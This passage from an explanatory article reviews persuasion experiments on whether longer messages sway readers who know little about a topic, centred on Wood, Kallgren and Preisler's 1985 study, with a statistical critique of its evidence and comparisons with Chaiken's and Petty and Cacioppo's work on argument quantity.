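# Message length as a persuasion shortcut, and how readers' prior knowledge changes its effect

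## How persuasion experiments work, and two ways of judging a message

Persuasion research, a branch of social psychology, studies how messages change people's opinions. One question is how a message's length, meaning its number of words, affects readers. Some readers seem to find a longer message more convincing even when the extra words add no new reasons. Psychologists explain this by the length heuristic, the rule of thumb that a longer message is probably better supported. How much readers rely on this rule seems to depend on their prior knowledge, meaning what they can recall about the topic before they start reading. The question now matters in practice too, because developers of language models pay people, many of them not experts, to judge long explanations that the models write.

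Suppose two people read the same long text against protecting the environment. It offers three reasons. Future generations will not be around to enjoy nature, because a nuclear war will have destroyed most life. Industrialists do not want environmental controls, because controls cost them money. And the country has to rely on coal, even though coal will make the air worse. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985) gave these reasons to students in Milwaukee in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*. One reader has followed environmental politics for years. She notices that the second reason explains why industrialists object without giving anyone else a reason to, and that the third concedes much of the opposing case. The other reader has never thought about the subject and has little to check the reasons against, but he can see that the author had a lot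 to say. Wood and colleagues found that length swayed readers like him and made little difference to readers like her.

### The design of an experiment

To find out whether a message changed people's minds, an experimenter has to know what they thought without it. Wood and colleagues measured the same students' opinions twice. The students first marked their opinion on environmental preservation on a 15-point scale, in a questionnaire that also covered six other social issues. One to two weeks later, they read the message and marked the scale again. Other researchers compare readers with people who never saw the message. Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, surveyed 18 separate undergraduates on a list of campus issues and placed the relevant issue fifth so that nobody would dwell on it. They ran this survey about two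 years after the main experiment and checked against older pilot data that opinion had not drifted. In the first of two experiments in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) used messages on two unrelated topics, and the readers of each served as the comparison group for the other. For the second experiment, she surveyed 125 separate students.

Asking readers for their opinion both before and after the message lets the experimenter correct for where each reader started, though it may also tip readers off or make them want to look consistent. Comparing them with a separate group avoids that problem but doesn't show how far any one person's opinion moved.

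The message normally argues against what the readers already believe, since readers who agree at the start can't be persuaded much further. Chaiken had 50 students rate opinion statements and picked two that they tended to reject. One said that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night, and the other that the university should switch from two semesters to a trimester system. On a 15-point scale where 1 meant strong agreement, their average ratings were 10.72 and 10.54.

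Experimenters also hide the purpose of the study, because people who suspect someone is trying to influence them may resist or give the response they think is wanted. Wood and colleagues told their students that reading another person's opinion would help them examine their own more critically. Petty and colleagues said that the university wanted taped policy statements rated for broadcast quality.

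The experimenter then hands out different versions of the message at random. If the versions differ only in length, a later difference in average opinion between the groups comes from either length or chance. Researchers often vary two features at once, for example by writing long and short versions of both a strong and a weak message. These four versions let them test whether the effect of one feature depends on the other, which statisticians call an interaction. Experimenters can measure readers' prior knowledge but cannot assign it at random, so a difference between knowledgeable and ignorant readers might come from something associated with knowledge, such as interest in the topic.

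An opinion scale measures whether a reader's opinion changed, but not why, so researchers also use thought listing. After the opinion question, readers get two or three minutes to write down their thoughts about the message, and two coders sort these thoughts independently. Wood and colleagues sorted them by target (the speaker, the message as a whole, or a particular point in it) and by whether they were positive, negative or neutral. For example, "The guy was a jerk" was coded as a negative thought about the speaker, "I didn't believe his claims about unemployment" as a negative thought about a particular point, and "He talked a lot" as a neutral thought about the message as a whole. The coders agreed fairly well, with correlations between .68 and .89 depending on the category.

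Researchers expect readers who worked through the arguments to list thoughts about them, and they expect those thoughts to correspond to how far the readers' opinions moved. But readers list their thoughts after marking their opinions, so some of the thoughts may be justifications they came up with afterwards.

### What makes an argument "strong"

In these experiments, argument quality means how favourably readers respond to an argument, not how logically sound it is. The researcher first writes a pool of arguments for one position. In a trial run called the pretest, the researcher asks a separate group of people to think about the arguments and counts the thoughts they report. Arguments that draw mostly favourable thoughts go into the strong message, and arguments that draw mostly objections go into the weak one.

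Petty and colleagues chose their arguments in this way for a proposal that university seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. One strong argument was that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. One weak argument was that a friend of the message's author had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. The two messages were the same length and had eight arguments each. Pretest readers found them equally easy to follow, so the weak message was not simply more confusing. Students in the main experiment rated the strong arguments 8.9 and the weak ones 4.5 on an 11-point scale.

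A strong argument in this procedure need not be true. Petty and Cacioppo (1986) write in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* that researchers doing basic experimental work can construct strong arguments even if they have to fabricate information.

The communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe raised a sharper objection in 1990, which *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) quotes. If strong arguments are defined as the ones that persuade people who think about them, then finding that careful readers prefer strong arguments is like reporting that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried". If an experiment doesn't show the effect, the researcher can always conclude that the arguments were not strong enough or the readers not careful enough. In *The Effects of Structural and Grammatical Variables on Persuasion*, Areni similarly complains that researchers have generally treated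 argument quality as an "expedient methodological tool".

The objection is right about half of the claim. The definition of argument quality nearly guarantees that knowledgeable readers will respond to it, provided they read carefully. But a word count doesn't depend on readers' reactions, so if readers who know little about the topic change their attitudes more after a longer message, that result doesn't follow from a definition.

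There is also some evidence that the pretests measure more than an argument's popularity. For the 2002 study, two judges assessed Petty and Cacioppo's 18 arguments about the exam, nine strong and nine weak, using a checklist from argumentation theory. When an argument offered an explanation, for instance, they checked whether other explanations were plausible. The strong arguments received favourable answers on 89.66% of the checks and unfavourable answers on 3.10%, compared with 71.41% and 25.30% for the weak ones. The strong arguments were therefore better by an independent standard too, although the weak ones also did well on most checks.

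Ordinary readers may not be responding to that standard, though. In 1988, the marketing researchers Areni and Lutz split argument quality into how likely the proposal is to have the promised consequence and how desirable that consequence is. Their participants saw a difference between Petty and Cacioppo's strong and weak arguments only in desirability. The judges in the 2002 study found a difference in both, and the researchers concluded that Areni and Lutz's participants had missed the weaknesses in probability. If so, an argument can pass a pretest as strong largely because it promises something readers want. Hoeken, Hornikx and Linders (2020), in *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality*, found that the weak arguments used in studies ranged from those with merely less attractive consequences to those whose consequences were irrelevant to the participants.

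### Two accounts from the early 1980s

An earlier theory, the cognitive response approach, explained persuasion by the thoughts people have about a message. According to *Psychological processes underlying persuasion*, that approach covered only people who actively process what they read or hear, yet in numerous studies people had changed their opinions when they were unlikely to be thinking much. Two theories that also covered such cases appeared at nearly the same time. Both hold that people sometimes judge a message by its arguments and sometimes by something easier to assess. Psychologists now usually group them as "dual-process" models, and O'Keefe uses that label for this general picture in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*.

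Chaiken's version distinguishes systematic from heuristic processing. A systematic reader puts effort into understanding the arguments and working out whether they support the conclusion. A heuristic reader spends little effort and applies a simple rule from past experience, for example that experts can usually be trusted or that people generally agree with people they like. Such a rule needs a cue, a feature of the message or its source that can sway a reader who does not examine the arguments. In Chaiken's view, rules save effort but are less reliable, so someone who relies on them too much will accept some conclusions that a careful reading would have led them to reject, and reject some that they should have accepted. She therefore expected people to read systematically when it matters to them to be right, and to fall back on rules when little is at stake. The content of the message should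 then influence systematic readers more than its source does, while the source should matter more to heuristic readers. Her two experiments partly supported these predictions. In the first, the predicted differences appeared within each group of readers, but the contrast between the groups was statistically weak. In the second, the contrast between the groups was significant, but only the readers with little at stake showed a significant difference within their group.

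Petty and Cacioppo describe two routes to persuasion. On the central route, a person changes their mind by thinking about the merits of the arguments. On the peripheral route, a cue in the situation persuades them instead. The route depends on elaboration, which is how much careful thought a person gives to the information relevant to the issue. Elaboration runs along a continuum from none to complete, and the two routes are its ends. Cues have more influence as people scrutinise the arguments less. Petty and Cacioppo also predict that opinions people reach by the central route will last longer, resist counterarguments better and guide behaviour more reliably.

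Petty and colleagues tested the basic prediction in the exam study with 145 students. To vary involvement, or how much the topic matters to the reader personally, they told half the students that the exam might start the next year, which would affect them, and the other half that it might start in ten years. They also told half the students that the message drew on a report by a commission under a Princeton professor, and the other half that it drew on a report by a high school class. Argument quality mattered more to the students whom the exam would affect, and source expertise mattered more to the others. Both interactions were statistically significant, though the one with source expertise only just (p < .05, compared with p < .02 for argument quality).

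On this account, careful reading requires both motivation and ability. Involvement affects motivation. Ability depends on whether the message is understandable, whether anything distracts the reader, and how much the reader already knows. Petty and Cacioppo illustrate this with two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied and compares each answer with what he remembers. The other does not care or does not know the material, so he relies on general rules about tests, such as that the answer is seldom "a". He may understand every word of the question and still lack the knowledge to judge the answers.

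Lack of motivation and lack of ability can therefore both lead readers to rely on shortcuts. An uninterested reader could examine the arguments but does not bother, while an interested reader who knows little about the subject wants to examine them but, as Petty and Cacioppo put it, may be forced to rely on shortcuts. Telling the second reader to try harder would presumably not help much.

The two accounts are similar, but Wood and colleagues, citing Chaiken, note a difference in a footnote. Heuristic processing means applying a learned rule. The peripheral route also includes conditioning, in which an opinion shifts because the topic has become associated with something pleasant or unpleasant (experimenters have used food and electric shocks). Conditioning doesn't require the person to infer anything. Wood and colleagues chose the narrower term, heuristic processing, to describe readers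 who know little about a topic. The choice matters for length because a rule, unlike a conditioned liking, can be right or wrong about the world.

### Where the length heuristic comes from

Chaiken's 1980 examples mostly concerned the source of a message: its expertise, its likability, the approval of an audience. Wood and colleagues credit a paper she gave in October 1982, at a meeting of the Society for Experimental Social Psychology in Nashville, with the suggestion that people may also process surface features of a message heuristically. They state the rule as "length implies strength". Petty and colleagues had already kept their messages equal in length in 1981 because they thought length could serve as a simple cue. They had also pointed out that Chaiken's own test of careful reading, which compared six arguments with two, was ambiguous, since someone who did not think about the arguments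 could still notice that there were many of them.

Wood and colleagues suggest that people learn this rule from experience. If the compelling messages a person has met tended to be longer and more detailed than the weak ones, that person can treat length as a sign of strength, even without being able to recognise strength directly. The explanation is plausible, but they offer it as a conditional and did not measure what their readers had experienced. The rule is also easy to apply, since a reader can see that a text is long without knowing anything about its subject.

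A high-knowledge reader can recall many relevant facts and experiences and use them to test the arguments. If the topic interests her enough, we would expect her to respond to the quality of the arguments and largely ignore the message's length. A low-knowledge reader can't test the arguments, so we would expect him to be swayed by length instead of quality.

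## The 1985 experiment that crossed message length with readers' knowledge

Wood and colleagues designed their Milwaukee experiment to test both expectations at once. They wrote four versions of a message against preserving the environment, varying its length and the quality of its arguments, and gave them out at random to students who knew a little or a lot about the subject. The students were taking psychology and received extra course credit. The results cover the 120 students who returned for the second session, out of 122 who attended the first.

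### The four messages

The message was an interview transcript that the researchers had made up and presented as coming from a campus opinion survey. The speaker, a graduate student in biology, said he was "not very strongly in favor of preservation" and gave three reasons. In the strong version, he said that environmental rules slow the economry, raise unemployment and use up money that firms would otherwise spend on things like worker safety. He added that the United States will need preserved land to grow grain for poorer countries, and that it should use more of its own coal and shale oil to depend less on foreign oil. In the weak version, he gave the reasons about nuclear war, industrialists and dirty coal.

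The strong version's speaker also cited more respectable sources, such as the *Wall Street Journal*, while the weak version's speaker relied on sources such as a friend's father who sat on the board of a car company in Detroit. A reader who knew nothing about the environment could therefore tell the two apart partly by whom the speaker quoted.

Each version had three arguments and came in a long and a short form. The long arguments averaged 160 words in the strong version and 158 in the weak one, and the short arguments averaged 83 and 71. Without the interviewer's opening questions, a long message ran to about 480 words, and a short one to about 250 if it was strong or 210 if it was weak. The long form takes perhaps two minutes to read and the short form perhaps one. The long arguments were wordier and more detailed but made essentially the same points, and pretest readers rated the two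 forms about equally strong and equally easy to understand.

### Sorting readers by what they could recall

The measure of prior knowledge came from an earlier study with students at the University of Massachusetts, reported in *Retrieval of Attitude-Relevant Information From Memory* (Wood, 1982). Wood gave students a sheet with the topic at the top and six boxes underneath, and allowed them two minutes to write one belief about the topic in each box. They then listed things they had done that related to it. She limited the time to capture the beliefs and experiences that come readily to mind, and said that the lists do not show everything a person knows.

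The Massachusetts students listed an average of 3.75 beliefs about environmental preservation and 2.83 actions. The lists were somewhat related to knowledge in the ordinary sense, since students who listed many actions also rated themselves as better informed and included 19 of the 25 students who belonged to groups such as the Sierra Club. The number of beliefs a student listed correlated only .30 with the number of actions, so Wood analysed the two lists separately.

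In 1985, Wood and colleagues gave students two minutes for each of two lists and added together the number of items on them. Two raters counted the separate items with almost perfect agreement. The low-knowledge group was the 39 students who listed fewer than four items in total, the medium group was the 41 who listed four to six, and the high-knowledge group was the 40 who listed more than six. Some low-knowledge students were therefore only one item short of the medium group. The groups are relative to other psychology students in Milwaukee and aren't based on any outside standard of expertise.

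### What happened to opinions

Before the message, the students strongly favoured preservation, averaging 2.18 on a scale from 1 (very favourable) to 15 (very unfavourable). Afterwards they averaged 4.21, so the message moved them about two points towards the speaker's position. The table gives each group's average opinion after reading, statistically adjusted for small differences in where the groups started. Higher numbers are closer to the message. The last two columns show the length effect (the average for the long versions minus the average for the short ones) and the quality effect (the average for the strong versions minus the average for the weak ones).

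| Readers' knowledge | Strong, long | Strong, short | Weak, long | Weak, short | Length effect | Quality effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.92 | 3.59 | 5.86 | 4.21 | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| Medium | 4.65 | 4.08 | 3.46 | 3.63 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| High | 4.01 | 3.95 | 2.93 | 2.76 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Low-knowledge readers ended up about a point and a half closer to the speaker's view after a long message than after a short one, whereas length made almost no difference to high-knowledge readers. High-knowledge readers moved about a point further toward the speaker's view after strong arguments than after weak ones, while low-knowledge readers moved somewhat further after the weak ones.

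Low-knowledge readers of the long weak message had the highest average in the table, 5.86. They moved more than three and a half points from the common starting point, further than any group moved after the strong arguments. High-knowledge readers of the short weak message moved only about half a point. This is the most striking comparison in the experiment, but each of the twelve cells had only 8 to 14 readers. Among low-knowledge readers, the gap between the long weak message and the long strong one is 0.9 points, which chance could easily produce with groups of that size. No group came to oppose preservation on average, since even 5.86 is on the favourable side of the scale's midpoint of 8.

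Length made little difference to the medium-knowledge readers, who behaved much like high-knowledge readers. The researchers had thought this group might respond to both length and quality.

### Whether knowledge changed the effect of length

People usually take this experiment to show that message length has a larger effect on readers who know little about the topic than on those who know a lot. Testing that claim means testing the interaction between length and knowledge. Wood and colleagues used an F test, which compares the differences between groups with the scatter among readers in the same group. The larger F is, the less often chance alone would produce differences at least that big, and the p value is how often it would. By convention, psychologists call a result significant when p is below .05.

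The interaction between length and knowledge was not significant (F = 1.84, p < .17). A narrower test of whether the effect of length declined steadily from the low-knowledge group to the high-knowledge group came closer but was also not significant (F = 2.85, p < .10). The evidence that knowledge changes the effect of length therefore rests on separate comparisons within each group, which the researchers had planned in advance. Long messages were significantly more persuasive than short ones among low-knowledge readers (F = 6.73, p < .05), but not among medium- or high-knowledge readers (F below 1 in both groups).

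Those separate results don't by themselves show that the groups differ. The statistician Andrew Gelman explained why in a short post, *The difference* (2005). Suppose one experiment estimates an effect of 25 and another estimates an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance. The first result is clearly significant and the second clearly isn't, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of about 14, so the two experiments are quite compatible with the same underlying effect.

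The same arithmetic works for the 1985 figures. When a test compares just two averages, the square root of F is the difference divided by its standard error. For low-knowledge readers, the length effect was 1.49 and F was 6.73, so the standard error was about 0.57. The comparisons of strong and weak messages give the same standard error in all three groups, so it should be about right for the length effect among high-knowledge readers too.

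The effect of length on low-knowledge readers could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.4 and 2.6 points (a 95 percent confidence interval). For high-knowledge readers, the estimate is 0.1 and the interval runs from about −1.0 to 1.2, so we cannot rule out that a longer message moved them by a full point. The difference between the two groups is about 1.4 points, with a standard error of 0.81 and an interval from −0.2 to 3.0. The data also fit a simpler account, in which doubling the length moved all readers by about 0.6 points and the groups differed by chance.

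Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) include this inference in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*. They illustrate it with two simulated groups of 20, in which a correlation is significant in only one group even though the relationship is practically the same in both. They recommend comparing the groups directly in one test.

Researchers still often skip that step. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* (Olivier, Brown and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 articles whose titles claimed that males and females responded differently. In 111 of them, the researchers had tested each sex separately and treated the difference in significance as a difference between the sexes. In another 18, they had run the direct test, found no significant difference, and made the claim anyway.

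The 1985 paper is closer to those 18 articles than to the 111. Wood and colleagues ran the right test and reported the result, so a careful reader can see the problem. But their abstract contrasts the groups without mentioning that the direct comparison between them fell short of statistical significance.

The experiment gives reasonable evidence that longer messages were more persuasive for students who could recall little about the topic. It gives no good evidence that length affected students who could recall more, but it doesn't show that length had no effect on them. It gives only weak evidence that length affects the two groups differently.

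The evidence is weak, but it still counts for something. The researchers had predicted the direction of the difference, and a test that counts only differences in that direction would halve the p value for the narrower test, bringing it just under .05. The length effect among low-knowledge readers was also about the same size in two quite different texts, at 1.3 points for the strong message and 1.7 for the weak one, so it is less likely to have come from odd wording in one of them.

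An experiment of this size would also often produce a nonsignificant interaction even if the claim were true. If the real difference between the groups were exactly the observed 1.4 points, the narrower test would come out significant only about four times in ten with 120 readers. The researchers would have needed more than 300 readers to find the difference four times in five. The true difference may well be smaller than the observed one, because small experiments that yield a significant effect tend to overestimate its size, as Makin and Orban de Xivry also point out.

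The evidence on argument quality is stronger than the evidence on length. The effect of quality increased steadily from the low-knowledge group to the high-knowledge group, and this trend was significant (F = 5.63, p < .05), although the broader interaction test just missed significance (F = 2.78, p < .07). But the finding on quality is less informative than the one on length. The researchers had used pretests to choose arguments that gave strong or weak support, so it was to be expected that the strong ones would do more to persuade readers who could judge them well.

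### Other limits of the design

Because the researchers could measure students' knowledge but not assign it, how much the students cared about the environment may explain some of the differences between the groups. Sorting the students into three groups also lost information, since a student who listed no items counted the same as one who listed three.

The experiment also used only one topic, on which nearly all the students started out on the same side, and one set of strong and weak arguments. Length might affect readers differently in a passage about nuclear war than in one about tax law. The responses of the 120 students give some evidence of how other students would respond to these four texts, but not of how the same students would have responded to other texts. Separating the effect of length from the effect of these particular passages would require repeating the experiment with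 many topics and messages.

Averaged over the four messages, readers who could recall more changed their opinions less. From least to most recall, the groups ended up at about 4.6, 4.0 and 3.4, a clear downward trend (F = 9.37, p < .01). Wood had found the same pattern in 1982 with 65 readers and a single four-argument message on the same topic. Students who had listed many actions changed their opinions less than those who had listed few, and they wrote down more counterarguments (an average of 2.6 compared with 1.4). The experiments therefore give stronger support to the idea that knowledge makes people harder to persuade than to the idea that ignorance makes them sensitive to length.

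### What the readers wrote down

The researchers expected high-knowledge readers to list thoughts about particular arguments and low-knowledge readers to list thoughts about the message as a whole.

The lists partly supported this. High-knowledge readers wrote about 1.6 thoughts each on particular arguments, compared with about 0.9 for low-knowledge readers, and the trend across the three groups was significant. Low-knowledge readers wrote more thoughts about the message as a whole (about 1.6) than medium-knowledge readers did (about 1.1). They also wrote more of these than high-knowledge readers (about 1.4), but that difference was not significant at the usual level. The difference among the groups in the kinds of thoughts they listed also just missed significance (p < .06).

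Thoughts about the message as a whole are a loose sign of the length heuristic, however. The category included remarks such as "He talked a lot", but also "His ideas were OK" and "His statistics were questionable", which have nothing to do with length. If low-knowledge readers had been consciously judging the message by its length, we might also expect them to have listed more of these thoughts after long messages, but they listed about 1.6 after a long message and 1.7 after a short one. People can apply a rule without having a thought that they would write down, so this doesn't refute the heuristic, but the lists don't show that readers used it.

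The researchers then tested whether readers' thoughts correlated with changes in their opinions. Among high-knowledge readers, those with more positive thoughts about the arguments tended to change their opinions more (r = .28, p < .10). Among low-knowledge readers, those with more positive thoughts about the message as a whole tended to change more (r = .27, p < .15). The theory predicts this pattern, but neither correlation was significant, and the correlations did not differ significantly between the two groups.

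The low-knowledge readers recalled 2.49 of the three arguments on average, and the high-knowledge readers recalled 2.73. Skimming the text and noticing only its length therefore can't explain why length persuaded the low-knowledge readers.

### Two ratings that complicate the story

Low-knowledge readers evidently saw a large difference between the strong and weak messages, nearly as large as the one high-knowledge readers saw. After giving their opinions, the students rated how strong, carefully thought out, convincing and fair the message was, and the researchers combined these ratings into a single validity score. Low-knowledge readers gave the strong messages about 10.5 out of 15 and the weak ones about 6.4, while high-knowledge readers gave them 10.3 and 5.8. Low-knowledge readers also listed more favourable thoughts and fewer objections after the strong message, but their opinions didn't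 reflect the difference in quality. These results don't fit very well with the simplest explanation for why people who know little about a topic go by length, which is that they can't tell good arguments from bad ones.

Wood and colleagues suggest that low-knowledge readers could recognize the strong message from surface features, namely its statistics and respectable sources. These readers might have been less sure of this judgment than of one based on length, and so relied on it less when forming an opinion. This is possible, but the researchers did not ask the students how confident they were. Petty and colleagues had found the same pattern in their 1981 exam study, where readers with little at stake also rated the strong arguments as better without being more persuaded by them.

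The validity ratings are hard to reconcile with the heuristic. If readers reason that a long message is probably better supported, low-knowledge readers should have rated the long messages as more valid. They rated them only about half a point higher, and the researchers found no significant effect of length on these ratings in any group. The largest gap was among high-knowledge readers, whom length was not supposed to influence, and who rated the long messages about 1.4 points higher.

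The students also rated how expert, well read and knowledgeable the speaker seemed, and overall they thought him more expert when his message was long (F = 3.79, p = .05). The effect of length did not differ significantly between low- and high-knowledge readers. The averages, though, show hardly any effect among low-knowledge readers, who gave the speaker of the strong message 10.73 when it was long and 10.74 when it was short, and the speaker of the weak message 8.29 and 8.36. High-knowledge readers gave him 11.67 and 10.08 for the strong message, and 9.13 and 6.30 for the weak one. As with the opinions, these averages do not show that length impressed only the knowledgeable readers. But they make it unlikely that low-knowledge readers were persuaded because a long message made the speaker look like an expert.

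Wood and colleagues take the high-knowledge readers' ratings as a sign that people can read carefully and use shortcuts at the same time. In their view, knowledgeable readers also noticed the message's length and thought better of the speaker for it, but their own examination of the arguments had more influence on their opinions.

In the 1985 experiment, every group rated the speaker as more expert when he gave the strong arguments. Reimer, Mata and Stoecklin, in an article in *Current Research in Social Psychology*, found that argument quality affected attitudes partly by changing how expert the source seemed, and that this tended to be more pronounced among readers who rated their own expertise as low. If that is right, readers can treat arguments as evidence of the speaker's expertise as well as reasons for the conclusion. It would then be odd that the low-knowledge readers in Milwaukee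 thought the speaker with the strong arguments more expert but were no more persuaded by him.

### Replication

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the length-by-knowledge result. Such an experiment would vary the length of a message and sort readers by how much they can recall about its topic. One may exist in a thesis or under a different description. The lack of a published replication matters more here than it would for a result established by a large experiment, because the original statistics are weak.

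The original researchers moved on to other questions. Kallgren and Wood (1986), in *Access to attitude-relevant information in memory as a determinant of attitude-behavior consistency*, used the listing measure again to study whether people act in line with their opinions. They summarised the 1982 and 1985 experiments as showing that new information has less impact on people who can recall a lot about the topic, which is the better supported finding. Wood and Kallgren (1988), in *Communicator Attributes and Persuasion*, studied the features of the person delivering the message instead of the message itself.

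The nearest large replication is of a related experiment, which found that argument quality mattered more to some readers than to others, depending on their need for cognition, or how much they enjoy thinking hard. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat it, by Ebersole and colleagues in 2016 as part of the Many Labs 3 project. With 2,365 participants, they confirmed that people find strong arguments more compelling than weak ones (F = 79.9), but they could not reliably detect the original interaction between argument quality and need for cognition.

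That replication suggests some caution about effects that depend on what kind of person is reading. Even with about twenty times as many people as took part in Milwaukee, the difference between readers was not easy to find, though the effect of argument quality was. The replication didn't vary length or measure knowledge, so it didn't test whether Wood and colleagues were right.

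## What counts as a longer message: words, arguments or detail

Researchers have lengthened messages by using more words to give the same reasons, by giving more reasons, and by giving more detail or evidence for each reason. The difference should matter a great deal to a reader who wants to know whether the conclusion is right, though one who only glances at the text may not notice it. The table shows an invented argument of 19 words and three ways of lengthening it to 47.

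| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Short | The town should close Mill Street to cars, because fewer children would get hurt on the way to school. |
| More words | When all is said and done, and looking at the matter as a whole, the town really should go ahead and close Mill Street to cars, because if it did that, fewer children would get hurt while they were on the way to school in the morning. |
| More reasons | The town should close Mill Street to cars, because fewer children would get hurt on the way to school. The shops would also get more customers on foot. People who live there would sleep better. The buses would no longer get stuck there behind badly parked cars. |
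| More detail | The town should close Mill Street to cars, because fewer children would get hurt on the way to school. Cars hit eleven children there in the past three years, nine of them before school. The next town closed its school street in 2019, and injuries there halved. |

The wordy version gives the reader nothing new to weigh. The version with more reasons adds three benefits, which might be worth having even if the street is already safe. The detailed version includes only the original benefit but makes it more believable, provided the figures are right. All three are the same length, but argument quantity, the number of separate reasons, is four in the version with more reasons and one in the other two.

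The line between a reason and a detail isn't always sharp. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* defines arguments as "bits of information contained in a communication" that bear on the reader's judgment of a proposal's merits. By that definition, the eleven injured children and the neighbouring town are each arguments, so the detailed version has three, though most people would probably count one reason with two pieces of support. The distinction between how desirable a consequence is and how probable it is, which Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken also use in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, helps separate reasons from details. A new reason usually adds another desirable effect, while detail usually makes an effect already promised look more probable.

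The experiments often mix differences in words, arguments and detail. The long arguments in the 1985 experiment, for instance, were both wordier and more detailed. Wood and colleagues supported the rule that length implies strength by citing an experiment in which readers agreed more with nine arguments than with three. Nine arguments also take up more room than three, so those readers could have been responding to the number of arguments or just to the amount of text.

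### Six arguments or two

Chaiken's first experiment in 1980 varied the number of arguments in a message. Her results cover 183 students at the University of Massachusetts, who read an interview in which a university administrator argued either for less sleep or for a trimester system. He gave either six arguments or two drawn at random from the six. Before that, he either praised undergraduates as responsible and mature or called them irresponsible and immature, so that readers would like or dislike him. The students expected to return for a second session and discuss one of the topics, first with an interviewer and then in a group. The involved readers read a message on the topic they expected to discuss, and the others read a message on the other topic.

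Chaiken treated the number of arguments as part of the message's content, so she expected it to matter only to involved readers, who would study that content. The table gives the average opinion change towards the speaker's position on a 15-point scale, both right after reading and about ten days later. The last column is the change after six arguments minus the change after two, averaged over the likable and unlikable speakers.

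| Readers and time | Likable, six | Likable, two | Unlikable, six | Unlikable, two | Effect of four extra arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involved, at once | 2.79 | 2.20 | 3.28 | 0.48 | 1.70 |
| Uninvolved, at once | 3.16 | 1.98 | 1.41 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Involved, ten days later | 3.02 | 2.48 | 2.15 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Uninvolved, ten days later | 2.53 | 0.70 | 1.54 | 0.47 | 1.45 |

The experiment gives decent evidence that the four extra arguments persuaded readers overall right after reading (F = 6.14, p < .05), but very little evidence that they persuaded only the involved readers. People usually remember that the effect was significant for involved readers (F = 4.62, p < .05) but not for uninvolved ones (F = 1.48). However, the extra arguments moved the uninvolved readers in the same direction, by about half as much, and the direct test of whether the two groups differed was far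 from significant (p = .24). Based on the F value, the effect on uninvolved readers could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 2.1 points.

An experimenter who did not know which version each student had read later phoned the students, pretending to conduct a campus opinion survey. This time, the extra arguments made a bigger difference to the uninvolved readers than to the involved ones. This reversal of the first result could easily be chance, and the phone survey used a cruder five-point scale that Chaiken converted to 15 points. Still, the later figures alone would suggest the opposite conclusion about who responds to the number of arguments.

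Among involved readers, nearly all of the immediate effect of extra arguments came from the unlikable speaker. His six arguments moved them 2.8 points further than his two, compared with a gap of 0.6 for the likable speaker. In Chaiken's second experiment, involved readers who got a single argument reported relying more on whether they liked the speaker. She suggested they may have thought one argument was too little to judge by. The same idea fits the first experiment, where liking the speaker mattered little to involved readers who had six arguments but a lot to those who had only two. If she is right, a message with few reasons can lead even careful readers to use shortcuts.

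Students who got the longer, six-argument messages also spent more time reading, reported putting more effort into it, wanted to be better informed about the topic and rated it as more important. Argument quantity therefore affected involvement, which the experiment was meant to vary separately. Petty and Cacioppo's theory allows for this. It holds that a feature of a message can serve as an argument, serve as a cue, or change how much the reader thinks, and argument quantity might do all three at once.

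Extra arguments also brought diminishing returns in memory. Students who read two arguments recalled 1.56 of them on average, and students who read six recalled 2.81, so tripling the number of arguments less than doubled the number recalled.

### Nine arguments or three

Petty and Cacioppo (1984), in *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality*, added argument quality to the design. They had 168 undergraduates read a message in favour of the senior exam and varied involvement through the exam's starting date, as in the 1981 study. The message gave three or nine arguments, either all strong or all weak, making eight conditions with about 21 students in each. The students then rated the exam on four nine-point scales, such as good or bad and wise or foolish, and listed their thoughts.

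Students with little at stake agreed more when given nine arguments than when given three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Researchers writing in a Rotman School of Management publication attribute this to a simple rule that more is better. Students with more at stake agreed more when given nine strong arguments than three strong ones, but less when given nine weak arguments than three weak ones.

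In a preliminary experiment, Petty and Cacioppo combined three strong arguments and three weak ones in a single message. Uninvolved readers agreed more with these six arguments than with either set of three alone. Involved readers agreed no more with the six than with the three strong ones.

The two studies disagree only about uninvolved readers. Petty and Cacioppo found that these readers used argument quantity as a cue, while Chaiken found that quantity mattered to involved readers but not to uninvolved ones. Quantity also mattered to Petty and Cacioppo's involved readers when the arguments were strong. Chaiken did not vary argument quality, but if her arguments were reasonably good, her result for involved readers matches theirs.

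The disagreement may be due to chance, since Chaiken's uninvolved readers agreed more when given six arguments, though not significantly more. Her two groups may also have been too alike. When she asked how much they wanted to be well informed about the topic, the involved readers scored only 0.8 points higher on a 15-point scale (p < .06). If both groups cared about the topic almost equally, argument quantity should have affected them similarly, leaving little difference to detect.

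Another possibility is that uninvolved readers use whichever cue stands out most. Chaiken's readers had just met a speaker who either praised or insulted students like them, so they may have relied on that and paid less attention to how much he had to say. Petty and Cacioppo did not vary the speaker, so their readers had fewer cues competing for attention. Consistent with this, uninvolved readers in Chaiken's second experiment moved 4.68 points after one argument from a likable speaker and only 2.18 after five from an unlikable one. If they were applying the rule that more is better, their liking for the speaker outweighed it.

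None of these experiments tests that explanation. A test would give uninvolved readers three or nine arguments, with and without a speaker they have reason to like or dislike. If the cues do compete, the number of arguments should matter less when the speaker is memorable. The experiments also don't show whether nine arguments simply seem like a lot to readers while six do not.

### When extra arguments do nothing, or hurt

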